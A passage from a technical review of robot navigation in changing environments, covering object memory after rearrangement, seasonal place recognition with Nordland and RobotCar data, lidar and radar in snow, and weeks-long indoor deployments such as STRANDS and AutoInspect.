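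Check-then-revise also beat forgetting on moved targets, even though the old location was useless for finding them. One likely explanation is that, after a failed check, the agent still had a record of which rooms it had explored and where many other objects were, whereas the agent that erased its memory had to start again.

### The same search with and without a change

Moved and unmoved targets are different objects in different places, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the move. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison in the same 90 houses, with perfect perception. They first led each agent along a fixed route past two objects so it could store both. Then they asked it to find one, once in the unchanged house and once after a change.

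In the unchanged houses, every agent that kept object entries did better than forgetting. After a change, those agents' performance dropped sharply and frontier reset fell below forgetting, which lost only 2.2%. MSGNav and check-then-revise, which both check on arrival whether the target is there, lost less than 3D-Mem and frontier reset. Only check-then-revise deletes the entry when the target is missing.

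Success rates also drop when smaller objects move. *HSGNav* (Liao, Li et al., 2026) tested 3D-Mem and MSGNav in seven scanned homes, where household items moved from one surface to another, about half the time into a different room. 3D-Mem's success rate was 39.3% on ordinary searches and 21.4% when the agent had to find an item again after it had moved. MSGNav's rates were 39.3% and 26.2%. These drops are proportionally larger than in EvoNav-Bench. One reason may be that EvoNav-Bench moves objects only within a room, so an agent that goes to the old place may still be within 2 metres of the target, or at least see it.

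### When the check itself is wrong

The ranking changed with predicted perception. MSGNav, which is designed to cope with perception errors, came first with 54.8%, and check-then-revise fell from 67.4% to 49.0%. Check-then-revise was still slightly ahead of MSGNav on moved targets, but it was about ten points behind on unmoved ones, where it also did slightly worse than frontier reset, which never deletes anything. Faulty checks could explain this, because an agent that fails to recognise a chair deletes a correct entry.

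*Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a four-legged Spot robot used a vision-language model to look for four targets, including a blue office chair and an orange traffic cone. The model missed the target in 21 of the 63 images (33.3%) where a person could see it. It found the cone every time but missed the chair in 10 of 15 images.

Looking again from roughly the same viewpoint didn't help much, because the result matched the previous look 90% of the time. From three viewpoints, the model failed to detect the chair six times in a row, and the six results were the same after the researchers removed it. No rule based only on those results can distinguish a missing chair from one the model can't recognise.

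How much weight should one failed look carry, then? Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Remembered World*, compared several answers, using an agent that gives each possible location a probability. Ruling a place out completely after a failed look was worse than ignoring the look. The agent's top-ranked location was correct 42.7% of the time with the first rule and 63.0% with the second. The best rule, at 66.9%, lowered the probability according to how likely the agent was to have seen the object if it had been there. In one example, a coffee table starts with a probability of 0.62, and the view is good enough to reveal the object 93.1% of the time. After a failed look, the table's probability becomes

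0.62 × 0.069 / (0.62 × 0.069 + 0.38) ≈ 0.10.

The agent goes elsewhere next but may return to the table later.

Liao and colleagues, by contrast, found that deletion helped a great deal. They moved an object three times, then asked for it once more without moving it. When their agent kept entries it had found to be wrong, it went back to one of those places in 27.5% of the final searches and wasted 23.2% of its travel. With deletion, these figures fell to 3.9% and 3.2%. The two results are compatible because Liao and colleagues made wrong deletions easy to undo. Their agent inspected small objects from about a metre away, in several directions, and deleted only the record it had refuted. After a wrong deletion, a new sighting could put the object back in memory, and this happened in 93.3% of such cases.

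Shrote and colleagues chose a more cautious rule. After failing once to find an object at its remembered location, their robot keeps the memory but stops using it as a destination until it sees the object again. In all three trials with a stool that the researchers had removed, the robot chose to explore a new area, while a version that kept no record of the failed look chose the old location. The researchers recorded only the choice of destination, so the trials don't show how much time the rule saves.

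### When checking beats forgetting

An agent that forgets earlier searches avoids stale memory but takes longer routes. The difference in routes is clearest in a benchmark of small household objects by Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lifelong small-object navigation in changing object layouts*. On 245 searches, their agent had a success rate of 33.1% and an SPL of 9.2 with no memory of earlier searches. With a memory that it never corrected, success fell to 24.9%, but SPL rose to 14.2 because the agent took much shorter routes when it succeeded. Correcting the memory gave the best result on both measures, with 36.7% success and an SPL of 21.4.

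A small calculation shows when a check is worth the trip. Suppose, with invented distances, that going to the stored place and looking takes 8 metres, and a search from scratch takes 30. Let p be the probability that the object is still where it was. If the agent always recognises the object, checking first takes on average

8 + (1 − p) × 30 metres,

while forgetting always takes 30. Checking is shorter if p is greater than 8/30, or about 0.27. In EvoNav-Bench about 60% of targets after the first search had not moved. With p at 0.6, checking takes 20 metres on average and saves a third of the distance.

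Now let the agent miss a visible object with probability m. The check then succeeds with probability p × (1 − m), and the average becomes

8 + (1 − p × (1 − m)) × 30 metres.

At the overall miss rate of one third in the Spot tests, checking takes 26 metres. At the blue chair's miss rate of two thirds, it takes 32 metres, and forgetting requires less travel. This comparison slightly underrates checking, because an agent that searches from scratch can also miss the chair, and one that has checked still remembers the rest of the house. Checking helps most in large buildings, where a full search is long, and for objects that seldom move and are easy to recognise.

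### What the benchmark leaves out

EvoNav-Bench moves objects between searches but never adds or removes them, so every target is somewhere in the house and an agent is always right to keep looking. In a real home, a mug may be in the dishwasher or at the office, so the agent needs a rule for giving up. The benchmark also never opens or closes doors or drawers between searches. A closed door can block the usual route even when no object has moved, and the agent then has to find another way round before it can check whether the object is still there.

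The simulator also supplied the occupancy map, even in the tests with predicted perception. A real robot has to build that map from its own sensors, and mapping errors could trigger a frontier reset even when nothing has moved.

The program moves objects according to its own probabilities, not anyone's habits. In simulated homes, Gao and colleagues found that an agent relying on the last place it had seen an object succeeded in 84.4% of searches when nothing moved, 38.5% when objects followed household routines and 23.2% when they moved at random. Maps of daily rhythms can capture the pattern in household routines, but EvoNav-Bench has no such pattern for an agent to use.

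## The same outdoor routes through a year of seasons

One night of snow changes almost everything a camera records along a route, while the road, the buildings and the correct turns stay the same. Researchers measure how much this harms navigation by recording one route many times and testing whether a system with a map from one season can still locate itself in another.

### Three routes recorded again and again

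Three sets of recordings have become standard. They contain data from cameras, lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) and radar (which measures them with radio waves).

| Route | Length | Passes | Period | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordland railway, Norway | 728 km | 4 | One trip in each season | Video camera |
| RobotCar, Oxford | About 10 km | More than 100 | May 2014 to December 2015 | Six cameras, lidar, GPS and motion sensors |
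| Boreas, Toronto | About 8 km per drive | 44 drives, some on other routes | November 2020 to November 2021 | Camera, lidar, radar, GPS and motion sensors |

*Are We There Yet?* (Sünderhauf, Neubert and Protzel, 2013) introduced the Nordland recordings, about 40 hours of video filmed from a train in different seasons. The rails keep the camera in the same position on every trip, so almost nothing but appearance differs between seasons.

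The Oxford route changed in more ways. *1 Year, 1000km* (Maddern, Pascoe and colleagues) describes roadworks that forced detours and a junction where builders replaced the traffic lights with a roundabout. A person drove the car throughout, and the team wiped the lenses before every drive, a step a working robotaxi can't rely on. For *Boreas*, Burnett, Yoon and colleagues (2022) recorded radar and a powerful lidar together in sun, rain and falling snow, a combination the other two datasets lack.

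### From an image to a place

Visual place recognition means working out where a camera is by comparing its current image with stored ones. A neural network turns each image from an earlier trip into a vector (a list of numbers), which the system stores with the position where the image was taken. The same network later turns the current image, called the query, into a vector, and the system finds the nearest stored vector. If the distance between the two is below a threshold, the system accepts the match. Otherwise it rejects the match and relies on its previous position and its motion sensors.

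Snow can bring a wrong place nearer than the right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vector has only three entries, for greenery, straight edges and pale ground. (Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, which rarely have such clear meanings.)

| Image | Greenery | Straight edges | Pale ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway halt, summer, stored | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Gravel yard, summer, stored | 2 | 5 | 8 |
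| Railway halt, later that summer, query | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Railway halt, winter, query | 3 | 6 | 8 |

The summer query is √(1² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 from the stored halt and 7.9 from the gravel yard, so the system finds the right place. The winter query is 8.6 from the halt and 1.4 from the yard, so the system chooses the yard. The threshold doesn't help, because the distance is the same for the right match in summer and the wrong match in winter.

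The usual score is recall at 1, the share of queries whose nearest stored image shows the right place within a stated tolerance. *OptiCorNet* (2025) also gives the general form, recall at K, which counts a query as correct if any of the K nearest stored images shows the right place. Neither score measures how well a system decides whether to accept or reject a match.

*One year in a forest* (Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues, 2026) tested navigation software on a year of recordings from a forest in Quebec. One radar system used place recognition to correct its estimated path whenever it seemed to have returned to an earlier spot. In 48 runs it accepted 9,860 such matches, most of them wrong, because one stretch of forest road looks much like another. On average, these corrections raised its position error, measured as a percentage of the distance travelled, by about 44 percentage points. A camera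 system in the same test also found mostly false matches, but it gave each one a confidence weight, and they did little harm.

### How much of the seasonal gap remains

Rajani, Milford and Fischer (2026), in *DisPlace*, tested six recognition models on every pair of Nordland seasons. Comparing autumn and winter queries on the same summer map shows how much harder winter is. Five of the models appear here, from oldest to newest:

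| Model | Autumn queries | Winter queries | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetVLAD | 47.5% | 7.6% | 39.9 |
| CosPlace | 74.7% | 40.8% | 33.9 |
| MixVPR | 78.3% | 53.1% | 25.2 |
| SALAD | 78.4% | 61.5% | 16.9 |
| MegaLoc | 79.6% | 70.0% | 9.6 |

MegaLoc, published in 2025, has closed about three quarters of the gap that NetVLAD left. It still picks the right frame for only 70% of winter images, and for 69.8% of summer images when the map is from winter. With a spring map, it picks the right frame for 87.9% of winter images, probably because snow still lay on much of the line in spring.

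The scores depend heavily on how close a match must be to count as correct. Rajani and colleagues accept only the exact counterpart of each frame, which is one reason even autumn queries score below 80%. *Joint Multi-Condition Representation Modelling via Matrix Factorisation for Visual Place Recognition* (2025) reports much higher figures for MixVPR with a summer map, 95.8% in autumn and 78.4% in winter. A looser tolerance would explain the higher figures, but MixVPR still scores about 17 points lower in winter than in autumn.

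*Region Matters* (2026) and *AdaptVPR* (2026) accept any match within ten frames in their main Nordland test. The usual version of the dataset has 27,592 images per season, or roughly one every 26 metres of line, so a match could be about 260 metres out and still count. (Rajani and colleagues give the spacing as about 2.5 metres, but at that spacing the images would cover only 69 km.) That may be accurate enough for finding a train's general location, but a car's position must be known to within a lane. Both papers also include a harder test that matches 2,760 summer images against the full winter map, for which *AdaptVPR* allows an error of only one frame.

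Colour contributes a little to the gap, but most of the gap remains with grey images. *One Channel to Rule Them All* (2026) compares colour and grey images in three sets of Nordland results. With a summer map, colour images gave 94% to 96% on autumn queries and 71% to 78% on winter ones. Grey images did slightly worse in autumn but about one point better in winter, and one to five points better for summer queries on a winter map. Grass turns white and leaves fall, so a model that relies less on colour loses less.

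A good score on one route is weak evidence of how a method will perform on another. Recent tests on RobotCar mostly vary weather and lighting. With a map from an overcast day and a tolerance of about 5 metres, CosPlace recognised 96.1% of images taken in rain, 67.8% at dusk and 30.7% at night. *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?* (2026) finds that even methods with small remaining gaps on RobotCar have larger gaps on Nordland. An engineer who tested only on rainy images from Oxford could therefore badly underestimate the effect of a Norwegian winter.

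### Matching sequences instead of single images

A single snowy image may resemble the wrong place, but a sequence of images is less likely to match the wrong stretch of a route in the right order. SeqSLAM is based on this idea. Michael Milford and Gordon Wyeth published the method in 2012, according to Queensland University of Technology's *OpenSeqSLAM source code*, a free version of it.

Suppose that the train passes the snowy halt, then a bridge, then a row of houses. The distances to the right stretch of the summer map might be 8.6, 3.0 and 2.5, for a total of 14.1. The gravel yard is closer to the first image, with a distance of 1.4, but the two places after it look nothing like a bridge or houses, and their distances are 9.0 and 8.0. That stretch totals 18.4, so the sequence as a whole is closer to the right stretch. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy*, a survey by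 Kunze, Hawes and colleagues (2018), credits SeqSLAM with robust recognition across seasons.

The method is slow to compute and needs to collect several images before it can give a first answer. The classical version compares every query image with every stored image, then searches the resulting grid for runs of good matches. *DeepSeqSLAM* (2020) calls such methods highly inefficient and impractical for real driverless cars or large datasets. On the Nordland route, that paper's learned alternative cut the running time from about an hour to a minute. With sequences of only two images, it scored over 72% on a combined measure of accuracy, against 2% for SeqSLAM. These results are dated, and two images are very few for SeqSLAM to match, but the comparison shows how much SeqSLAM depends on longer sequences.

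Sequence matching also needs both recordings to be in order, as Rajani and colleagues point out. A train meets this requirement because it can't take a detour. On the Oxford route, roadworks sometimes sent the car down other streets, whose images had no counterpart in the usual sequence. A long snowy field or a uniform forest road causes a different problem, because many stretches fit the sequence about equally well.

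### Storing several experiences of each place

The other classic approach, proposed by Winston Churchill and Paul Newman in 2012, is for a robot to store separate "experiences" of the same place in different conditions. According to Kunze and colleagues, the robot then localises with whichever experience best matches its current view. If the map in the example also held a winter image of the halt with the vector (3, 6, 9), the winter query would be 1.0 from that image and still 1.4 from the gravel yard's summer vector, so the robot would choose the halt.

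Rajani and colleagues tested this by storing three Nordland seasons and using the fourth for queries. These are the results for winter queries:

| Model | Summer map | Spring map | All three maps | All three, with DisPlace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetVLAD | 7.6% | 11.2% | 12.6% | 27.2% |
| CosPlace | 40.8% | 56.0% | 57.5% | 73.5% |
| MixVPR | 53.1% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 83.9% |
| SALAD | 61.5% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 85.5% |
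| MegaLoc | 70.0% | 87.9% | 87.4% | 90.0% |

Using three maps worked far better than using the summer map alone, but barely better than using the spring map alone, and with MegaLoc it worked slightly worse than the spring map. Most of the benefit came from having one map that resembled the query. The other maps add useful images but also more chances for a wrong match.

DisPlace, the method that Rajani and colleagues propose, uses the differences between experiences to learn which parts of a vector to trust. For each possible weighted combination w of the vector's entries, it computes

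(wᵀ S_B w) / (wᵀ S_W w).

S_B describes how much the vectors vary between places, and S_W how much they vary between visits to the same place. The method keeps the combinations with the highest ratios and merges the experiences of each place into one shorter vector. In the example, suppose the straight-edges entry stays at 6 for the halt and 5 for the yard all year, while greenery and pale ground change with the snow. DisPlace would then rely mainly on the edges, and the winter query, whose straight-edges entry is 6, would match the halt even without a winter image.

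Keeping every experience takes memory and search time. For five passes of the Oxford route, CosPlace vectors took up 37.9 MB and each search took at least 4.4 milliseconds, compared with 4.3 MB and 0.65 milliseconds for DisPlace. Both are manageable for one short route, but storage without merging grows with the number of places, the number of passes and the length of the vectors, and some models' vectors are 8 or 16 times as long as CosPlace's.

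Collecting the experiences is often the harder part, because someone has to drive the route in each condition and record accurate positions. Part of the route may need less of this work. *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?* describes a map made from an autumn and a winter trip that share only a tenth of their images. A correction fitted on the shared part and applied to the whole map improved recall on summer queries for every method shown.

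Stored experiences help least in conditions unlike any the system has recorded. Rajani and colleagues note that DisPlace works best when the differences between its maps are representative of those it will meet in use, so a map built between May and September prepares a system poorly for its first winter. Forgetting is also risky because, as Kunze and colleagues point out, a place may return to its earlier state. The system can't tell from an image's age whether it will be useful again. In July, last January's images of a snowy street are out of season but will be useful again, whereas images of the Oxford junction from before its roundabout are obsolete.

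### Cameras, lidar and radar in snow and rain

Another option is a sensor that is less affected by appearance. Burnett and colleagues show that falling snow causes many false readings in a lidar scan but barely affects radar, because radar's longer waves pass through rain and snow more easily. Burnett, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared the two sensors on the Boreas recordings in *Are We Ready for Radar to Replace Lidar in All-Weather Mapping*. Lidar located the car most accurately, even in a snowstorm, though radar came close with a much smaller map. They concluded that earlier work had exaggerated the effect of moderate rain and snow on lidar.

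Lying snow is harder to deal with because it changes the shape of the ground. Boxan and colleagues measured its effects with a half-tonne robot that carried all three sensors along six forest and quarry routes. They recorded 64 km of data over twelve months, with temperatures from −34 °C to 25 °C. The table gives typical errors in the distance travelled, measured over stretches of 10 metres:

| System | Summer | Winter |
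|---|---|---|
| Wheel and motion sensors only | Under 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Lidar (WILN) | Under 0.6% | Under 0.6% |
| Camera (ORB-SLAM3) | 0.74–0.99% | 1.31–2.47% |
| Camera (cuVSLAM) | 1.30–1.85% | 1.90–7.35% |
| Camera (DROID-SLAM) | 3.79% | 2.24–43.66% |

The camera rows give ranges because the researchers grouped the images by how much usable detail they contained. In summer, 56% of the details that ORB-SLAM3 tracked were in the lower half of the image, where the ground is. In winter only 1.8% were, because smooth snow has almost no texture. The system then had to rely on trees and other distant objects, which are little help in estimating how far the robot has moved forward because they hardly shift in the image. Ploughed roads, textured snowbanks and the tracks of earlier vehicles reduced the problem. Radar errors did not clearly differ between seasons.

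But the forest was difficult in every season. Averaged over the year, wheel and motion sensors alone gave a position error of 3.6% of the distance travelled over longer stretches. The error was below 1% for the best lidar system, 8.7% for the best camera system without place recognition, and 13% for one radar system. These figures include turning errors, which the table leaves out.

With a map from another season, the best lidar system, 2Fast-2Lamaa, kept its error within about 2% for most combinations of seasons, but it ended some November runs early, probably because of a software fault. WILN finished most runs, but its error reached 44.5% when it compared winter scans with a summer map. A test that checked only whether the software finished would have counted that run as a success.

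Radar localization failed near the start in almost every test that involved winter data. The radar scans a single flat plane, so a snowbank changes much of the outline it detects, and tilting the robot also changes it. ORB-SLAM3 lost track within the first 100 metres on every map from another day. The other camera system, cuVSLAM, couldn't start on any map from another day, even one from the same season, so seasonal change can't explain all the camera failures.

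These figures come from one forest and one set of sensors. The lidar had 128 beams and could scan treetops as well as the ground, and a cheaper model with a narrower view might do much worse among snowbanks. Rain has received less attention in these comparisons. The 96.1% for CosPlace in Oxford suggests that rain alone need not reduce a camera's performance much, at least with clean lenses. The type of road also matters. Lisus, Leung and Barfoot (2026), in *Boreas Road Trip*, recorded 60 drives on nine more varied routes, totalling 643 km, and found that many leading methods did significantly worse there than on simpler roads.

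### Driving a route in another season

All the scores so far come from recordings. The camera on the Nordland train follows the rails whatever the software estimates, and the Oxford car had a human driver. If a policy steered too far left in the snow, the recording would have no images of what came next, so it can't show one mistake leading to others. Recognising the place is also only part of the task, since a car can correctly identify an Oxford junction and still drive as if the traffic lights were there.

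A closed-loop test, in which the system's own movements determine what it senses next, avoids this limitation. Boxan and colleagues ran one in March 2025 using teach and repeat, in which a person drives the robot along a route and the robot retraces it. The robot repeated a route of just over 500 metres from teaching runs made 4, 44 and 113 days earlier. With the oldest teaching run, lidar localisation failed where ploughing had left snowbanks up to 3 metres high. It worked again after the researchers discarded readings from less than 2.6 metres above the ground, which left mainly tall objects and treetops. Radar had trouble where the robot climbed onto unploughed snow, because the tilt pointed one side of the scan at the ground and the other at the sky.

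The test also revealed a fault that would not appear in tests on recorded data. On snow, the robot turned and moved differently from what its controller predicted. Localisation uses these predictions as its starting guess, so poor control led to poor localisation, which made the robot stray further from its path.

Other route-following robots have done well over long periods. Kunze and colleagues cite a system with multiple experiences that drove more than 140 km, 99.6% of it autonomously and some of it at night. Boxan and colleagues describe an earlier robot that measured distance with its wheels and used a single camera only to correct its heading, which requires far less from the camera than full localisation does. The robot followed its route in monthly tests from October to March, including in snow.

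These robots all followed a path that a person had shown them, and none used a learned navigation policy. The closest example in Kunze and colleagues' survey is PANS, an early self-driving vehicle whose neural network learned from human drivers how sharply to turn for a given image of the road. It steered itself for 98.2% of a 6,000-mile journey spread over six months, but that figure doesn't separate familiar conditions from new ones.

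Closed-loop tests across seasons are rare, even for robots that follow a taught path. Boxan and colleagues describe repeating a path this way with lidar or radar as "little assessed", and cite a review in which only 8% of methods for long-term localisation and mapping explicitly dealt with seasonal change. To isolate the effect of season on a learned policy, researchers would have to train it without any winter data, run it on the same route in summer and in snow, and supply its exact position from an external source both times. Any extra interventions in the snow would then be due to perception, prediction or the choice of movement, rather than to the robot losing its place.

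## Robots left running in one building for weeks

A robot on duty in an office or a care home has to keep going while staff prop doors open, visitors stand in the way and someone leaves a chair in the corridor. Two projects left robots running in such places for weeks and logged their failures. Software, hardware and configuration problems caused most of the failures that stopped the robots, but people and obstacles in the way caused many smaller ones.

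### Six long deployments

*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes wheeled robots that drove themselves to a charging station. Some monitored offices for a security company, for instance by checking whether fire doors were open. Others guided visitors and gave out information in a large care home for the elderly in Vienna. A run ended when the system failed beyond recovery or needed unplanned help from an expert.

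*AutoInspect* (Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, 2024) describes scheduled inspection rounds by Spot, a four-legged robot, first at a robotics test facility in Oxfordshire and then in the hall of the nearby JET fusion reactor.

| Deployment | Time in operation | Distance | Longest stretch without a serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRANDS, care home, 2014 | 21 days | 27.9 km | 7 days |
| STRANDS, offices, 2014 | 21 days | 20.6 km | 7 days |
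| STRANDS, care home, 2015 | 27 days | 23.4 km | 15 days |
| STRANDS, offices, 2015 | 35 days | 44.3 km | 28 days |
| AutoInspect, test facility, 2023 | 49 days | 13.6 km | 14 days |
| AutoInspect, fusion reactor, 2024 | 35 days | 15 km | 15 days |

The robots were idle for much of this time. In the 2015 office deployment, the robot spent 51% of its permitted working time, mostly office hours, on tasks. Spot walked for 13 hours in its 49 days at the test facility, on 84 missions that usually lasted less than 15 minutes. It completed 673 of 730 planned inspections.

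Because the robots spent little of each deployment on missions, the average time between interventions is much longer in clock time than in mission time. Staniaszek and colleagues logged 25 interventions at the test facility and classed 12 as minor, such as editing the route map or restarting a logging program. Excluding the minor ones, they report an average of 78 hours between interventions. (Dividing 49 days by the other 13 gives about 90 hours, so they must have counted somewhat differently.) But the robot spent only 13 hours on missions, so there was one intervention per mission hour. At the reactor, the average was 140 hours of clock time, or a little over three hours of missions. Clock time is still somewhat useful because certain faults build up while a robot is idle, but a company that wants its robot to walk all day should expect intervals closer to the mission-time figures.

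### What stopped the robots

| Deployment | Events | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| STRANDS, both sites, 2015 | 7 runs ended | 4 faults in hardware or software from outside the project, 2 bugs in the project's own software, 1 decorator who switched the robot off |
| AutoInspect, test facility | 13 interventions | 3 manual corrections of the robot's position; 3 restarts of navigation, 2 of the camera driver and 1 of localisation; 3 restarts of all the software; 1 reboot of the onboard computer |
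| AutoInspect, fusion reactor | 6 interventions | 5 restarts of all the software or the hardware, 1 smaller repair |

The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, a fault that a firmware update later fixed. Only one entry has an obvious link to a changing building, and in that case the robot stopped because a decorator turned it off at the power switch.

The 2014 results support the same conclusion. The STRANDS robots needed 36 runs to accumulate 42 days that year, mostly because programs crashed or locked up. In 2015, they needed only seven runs for 62 days. The offices and care homes were presumably no easier to navigate, but the engineers had made the software more robust, for example by restarting crashed components automatically.

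Some faults appear only in long deployments. At the test facility, heat built up in Spot's onboard computer until the processor slowed down, which triggered a bug in the localisation software. The restarts at the reactor came from a program that sometimes shut everything down when an operator reconnected. Staniaszek and colleagues noticed this second bug because construction and maintenance work at the reactor forced operators to change the robot's schedule more often.

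### Failures the robots recovered from

The short list of ended runs leaves out most of the trouble the STRANDS robots had. When a movement failed, the software worked through a list of recoveries. It could clear temporary obstacles from its map, wait and retry, reverse along the path it had come by, or display and speak a request for help. A recovery counted as successful if no further failure followed within one minute or one metre. These are the counts for 2015:

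| Failure | Successful recoveries | Unsuccessful recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | 177 | 148 |
| No valid path | 707 | 993 |
| Stuck on carpet | 16 | 247 |

The robots covered about 68 km that year, so they recovered from a problem roughly once every 75 metres. Many of these recoveries needed a person. Pressing the bumper cuts power to the wheels, so someone had to push the robot clear all 177 times this happened. A run ended only when the robot needed expert help, so none of these recoveries ended one. A company that counted every push as an intervention would report a far worse figure for the same weeks.

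It is unclear how many of these failures were due to distribution shift. Hawes and colleagues attribute navigation failures to changes such as people walking in front of the robot, and the recoveries clustered near doors and desks. But a narrow doorway is difficult even when nothing has moved, and the counts do not separate temporary changes, such as a passing visitor, from permanent ones, such as a new cupboard.

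### Why changed surroundings did so little damage

Both systems relied on the parts of a building that change least. The STRANDS robots located themselves by laser on a fixed map, and their surroundings were mostly walls. Each time a robot docked, the software reset its position to the known location of the charger, so errors could build up only between charges. The engineers also chose the routes by hand and marked some areas as forbidden. Spot compared lidar scans with a stored three-dimensional map. When something blocked one link in its network of routes, it planned a way around. A separate program compared scans from different missions and found objects the researchers had moved on purpose, as well as shelving that someone had moved without telling them.

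The two deployments are good evidence that a laser map of walls can remain usable for weeks while smaller objects move. Hand-written planners chose the robots' movements, so the deployments are weak evidence about learned navigation policies. They are also weak evidence about the effects of repainting, which barely changes a laser scan.

The logs also record repairs more clearly than the reasons for them. For example, someone had to correct Spot's position by hand three times at the test facility. The cause may have been the overheated processor, the moved shelving or something else.

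Short records like these could easily miss rare failures. Even if none of Spot's 165 missions at the two sites had failed because of changed surroundings, the true failure rate could still be 1.8% per mission. If missions were independent, that rate would produce no such failures in 165 missions about one time in twenty (0.982^165 ≈ 0.05). At two missions a day, it would cause about 13 failures a year.

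### Maps of daily rhythms

The STRANDS robots did not update their map of the walls, but they did learn when things happen. Frequency Map Enhancement (FreMEn), a method from this line of work, turns scattered observations into a forecast that depends on the time. The probability that a door is open at time t is a constant plus a few waves:

p(t) = p₀ + a₁ cos(2π(t − s₁)/T₁) + a₂ cos(2π(t − s₂)/T₂) + …

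Here p₀ is the share of all observations in which the door was open. Each wave has a period T (such as 24 hours or a week), a height a, and a peak time s. The software tries many periods, measures how well a wave of each period fits the observations, and keeps the few strongest waves. It sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

Take a door that a robot passes four times a day, with invented numbers. Over 90 days, it is open on 10% of passes at 01:00, 50% at 07:00, 90% at 13:00 and 50% at 19:00. The average, p₀, is 0.5. With evenly spaced observations, the height of the daily wave is twice the average of (share open − p₀) × cos(2π(t − 13)/24). The cosine is −1 at 01:00, 0 at 07:00, 1 at 13:00 and 0 at 19:00, so

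a = 2 × [(−0.4)(−1) + 0 + (0.4)(1) + 0] / 4 = 0.4.

The forecast is therefore p(t) = 0.5 + 0.4 cos(2π(t − 13)/24). It gives 0.78 for 10:00, although the robot has never passed the door at that time. A door that staff unlock at exactly 08:00 needs extra waves with shorter periods, because a single daily wave can only rise gradually.

Hawes and colleagues used such forecasts to choose routes. The robot logged how long each link between two points took and whether it got through, and FreMEn turned the logs into a probability of success for each time of day. Suppose that a corridor takes 30 seconds, a detour takes 60, and each failure costs another 120. At noon the corridor is crowded and the robot gets through with probability 0.6, against 0.95 on the detour. The expected times are

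30 + 0.4 × 120 = 78 seconds for the corridor, and

60 + 0.05 × 120 = 66 seconds for the detour.

The robot takes the detour. At three o'clock, when the corridor's probability is also 0.95, the corridor takes 36 seconds on average and becomes the better choice.

Suppose builders wall up the doorway after day 90. The robot finds it closed on every pass, but the old observations still count. After ten days, nine tenths of the data come from before the wall, so p₀ has fallen only to 0.45 and the height of the wave to 0.36. The forecast for 13:00 is still 0.81, and it takes another 80 days to fall to 0.45. A very slow wave could fit the drop sooner, but every wave rises again, so the forecast would then predict that the doorway reopens some months later. Discarding old observations faster would help the forecast adapt to the wall but would also erase slow rhythms, such as a door that staff prop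 open every summer.

The method suits recurring changes if the robot has been in the building long enough to record them. A 28-day run includes four weekends, which is enough to start learning a weekly pattern, but it is too short to cover a yearly cycle. After a lasting change, the robot needs to observe the place again, much as it checks whether an object has moved before relying on its memory.

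Acting on the forecasts also affects what the robot learns next. A robot that always takes the detour at noon collects no new data about the corridor at that time, and could keep avoiding it long after the crowds have gone. The care home robot used FreMEn to decide when and where to offer information on its screen. To counter this problem, its software scheduled some visits for times and places where the outcome was uncertain. The average number of people using the screen each day rose over the deployment, but without a control group, it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the scheduling.

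### A lost robot among moved furniture

Frequency maps are useful only while the robot knows where it is. The STRANDS robots started from a known dock, and AutoInspect's lidar matching needs an accurate first position from an operator or a known starting point. *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (Bilevich, Buber and Halperin, 2026) tested localization without an accurate first position. The researchers picked up a small wheeled robot and put it down at ten places in each of three sites, a laboratory, a large office floor and an apartment. People stood nearby, and the researchers moved some of the furniture where they could. The apartment map was a few days old, and the other two maps were a month old.

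The standard method was adaptive Monte Carlo localisation, which the STRANDS robots also used. It keeps a large set of estimates of the robot's position, favours those that fit the laser readings and replaces the rest at random. The researchers set the software to search the whole map as soon as they put the robot down.

| Site | Area | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 20 m² | 7 of 10, 59 seconds on average | 10 of 10, under 1 second |
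| Apartment | 70 m² | 2 of 10, 57 seconds | 10 of 10, 12 seconds |
| Office floor | 600 m² | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 16 seconds |

The new method uses 16 distance readings at a time. It starts with one box containing every possible position and heading, splits it into eight smaller boxes, and discards any box in which too few readings could match the map. It keeps splitting and discarding until the remaining boxes are very small. It keeps a box if 80% of the readings could match near a wall, or 70% further out, so a few readings can hit people or moved chairs without ruling out the correct position. As the robot moves, the software compares the remaining positions with the movement measured by the robot's own sensors and gradually narrows them down to one. It repeats the whole search with each new set of readings, so nobody has to tell it that the robot is lost.

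Bilevich and colleagues prove that the method always keeps the true position, to within a chosen precision, if enough readings match the map. To choose the percentages, they recorded the laboratory for a month and a kitchenette for a week with fixed laser scanners. About 75% to 83% of simulated readings matched, depending on the room and the distance from a wall. These figures describe typical conditions, but the proof requires a minimum that holds at every moment. A dense crowd may block more readings than the method allows for, and the researchers acknowledge that the robot can then lose its position until the crowd has passed.

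The test does not measure how much harm the moved furniture did, because the researchers did not repeat the placements with everything in its original position. The standard method did worst on the largest floor, where there are more places to confuse, so the floor's size may have contributed. Each site also had only ten placements, and a method that works 74% of the time would succeed in all ten about once in twenty such tests. Still, the gap between 0 and 10 on the office floor is far too large to be due to chance.

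The new method also did better in ordinary driving, though by a smaller margin. On laps of the office floor, where normal use had shifted the furniture, the average heading error was about 5 degrees with the new method and 25 degrees with the standard one.

### A robot that sets its own exercises

The robots described so far updated forecasts or positions, but not the rules that turned these into movements. A robot could also retrain the navigation policy itself in the building where it works, but someone usually has to supply the tasks and score the attempts. *AllDayNav* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both automatically.

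The policy first learns in simulated buildings, mostly by imitating shortest routes to the place shown in a goal picture. In the new building, the robot explores and stores pictures of views that differ enough from those it already has, and a vision-language model generates a description of each. After every ten trips, or whenever the collection has grown by a fifth, the model uses the descriptions to generate 50 instructions, such as "Find the coffee machine". The system picks an instruction at random and searches for the stored picture that best matches it. If no picture fits well, it uses one from the internet, so the robot searches for things it may not have seen yet.

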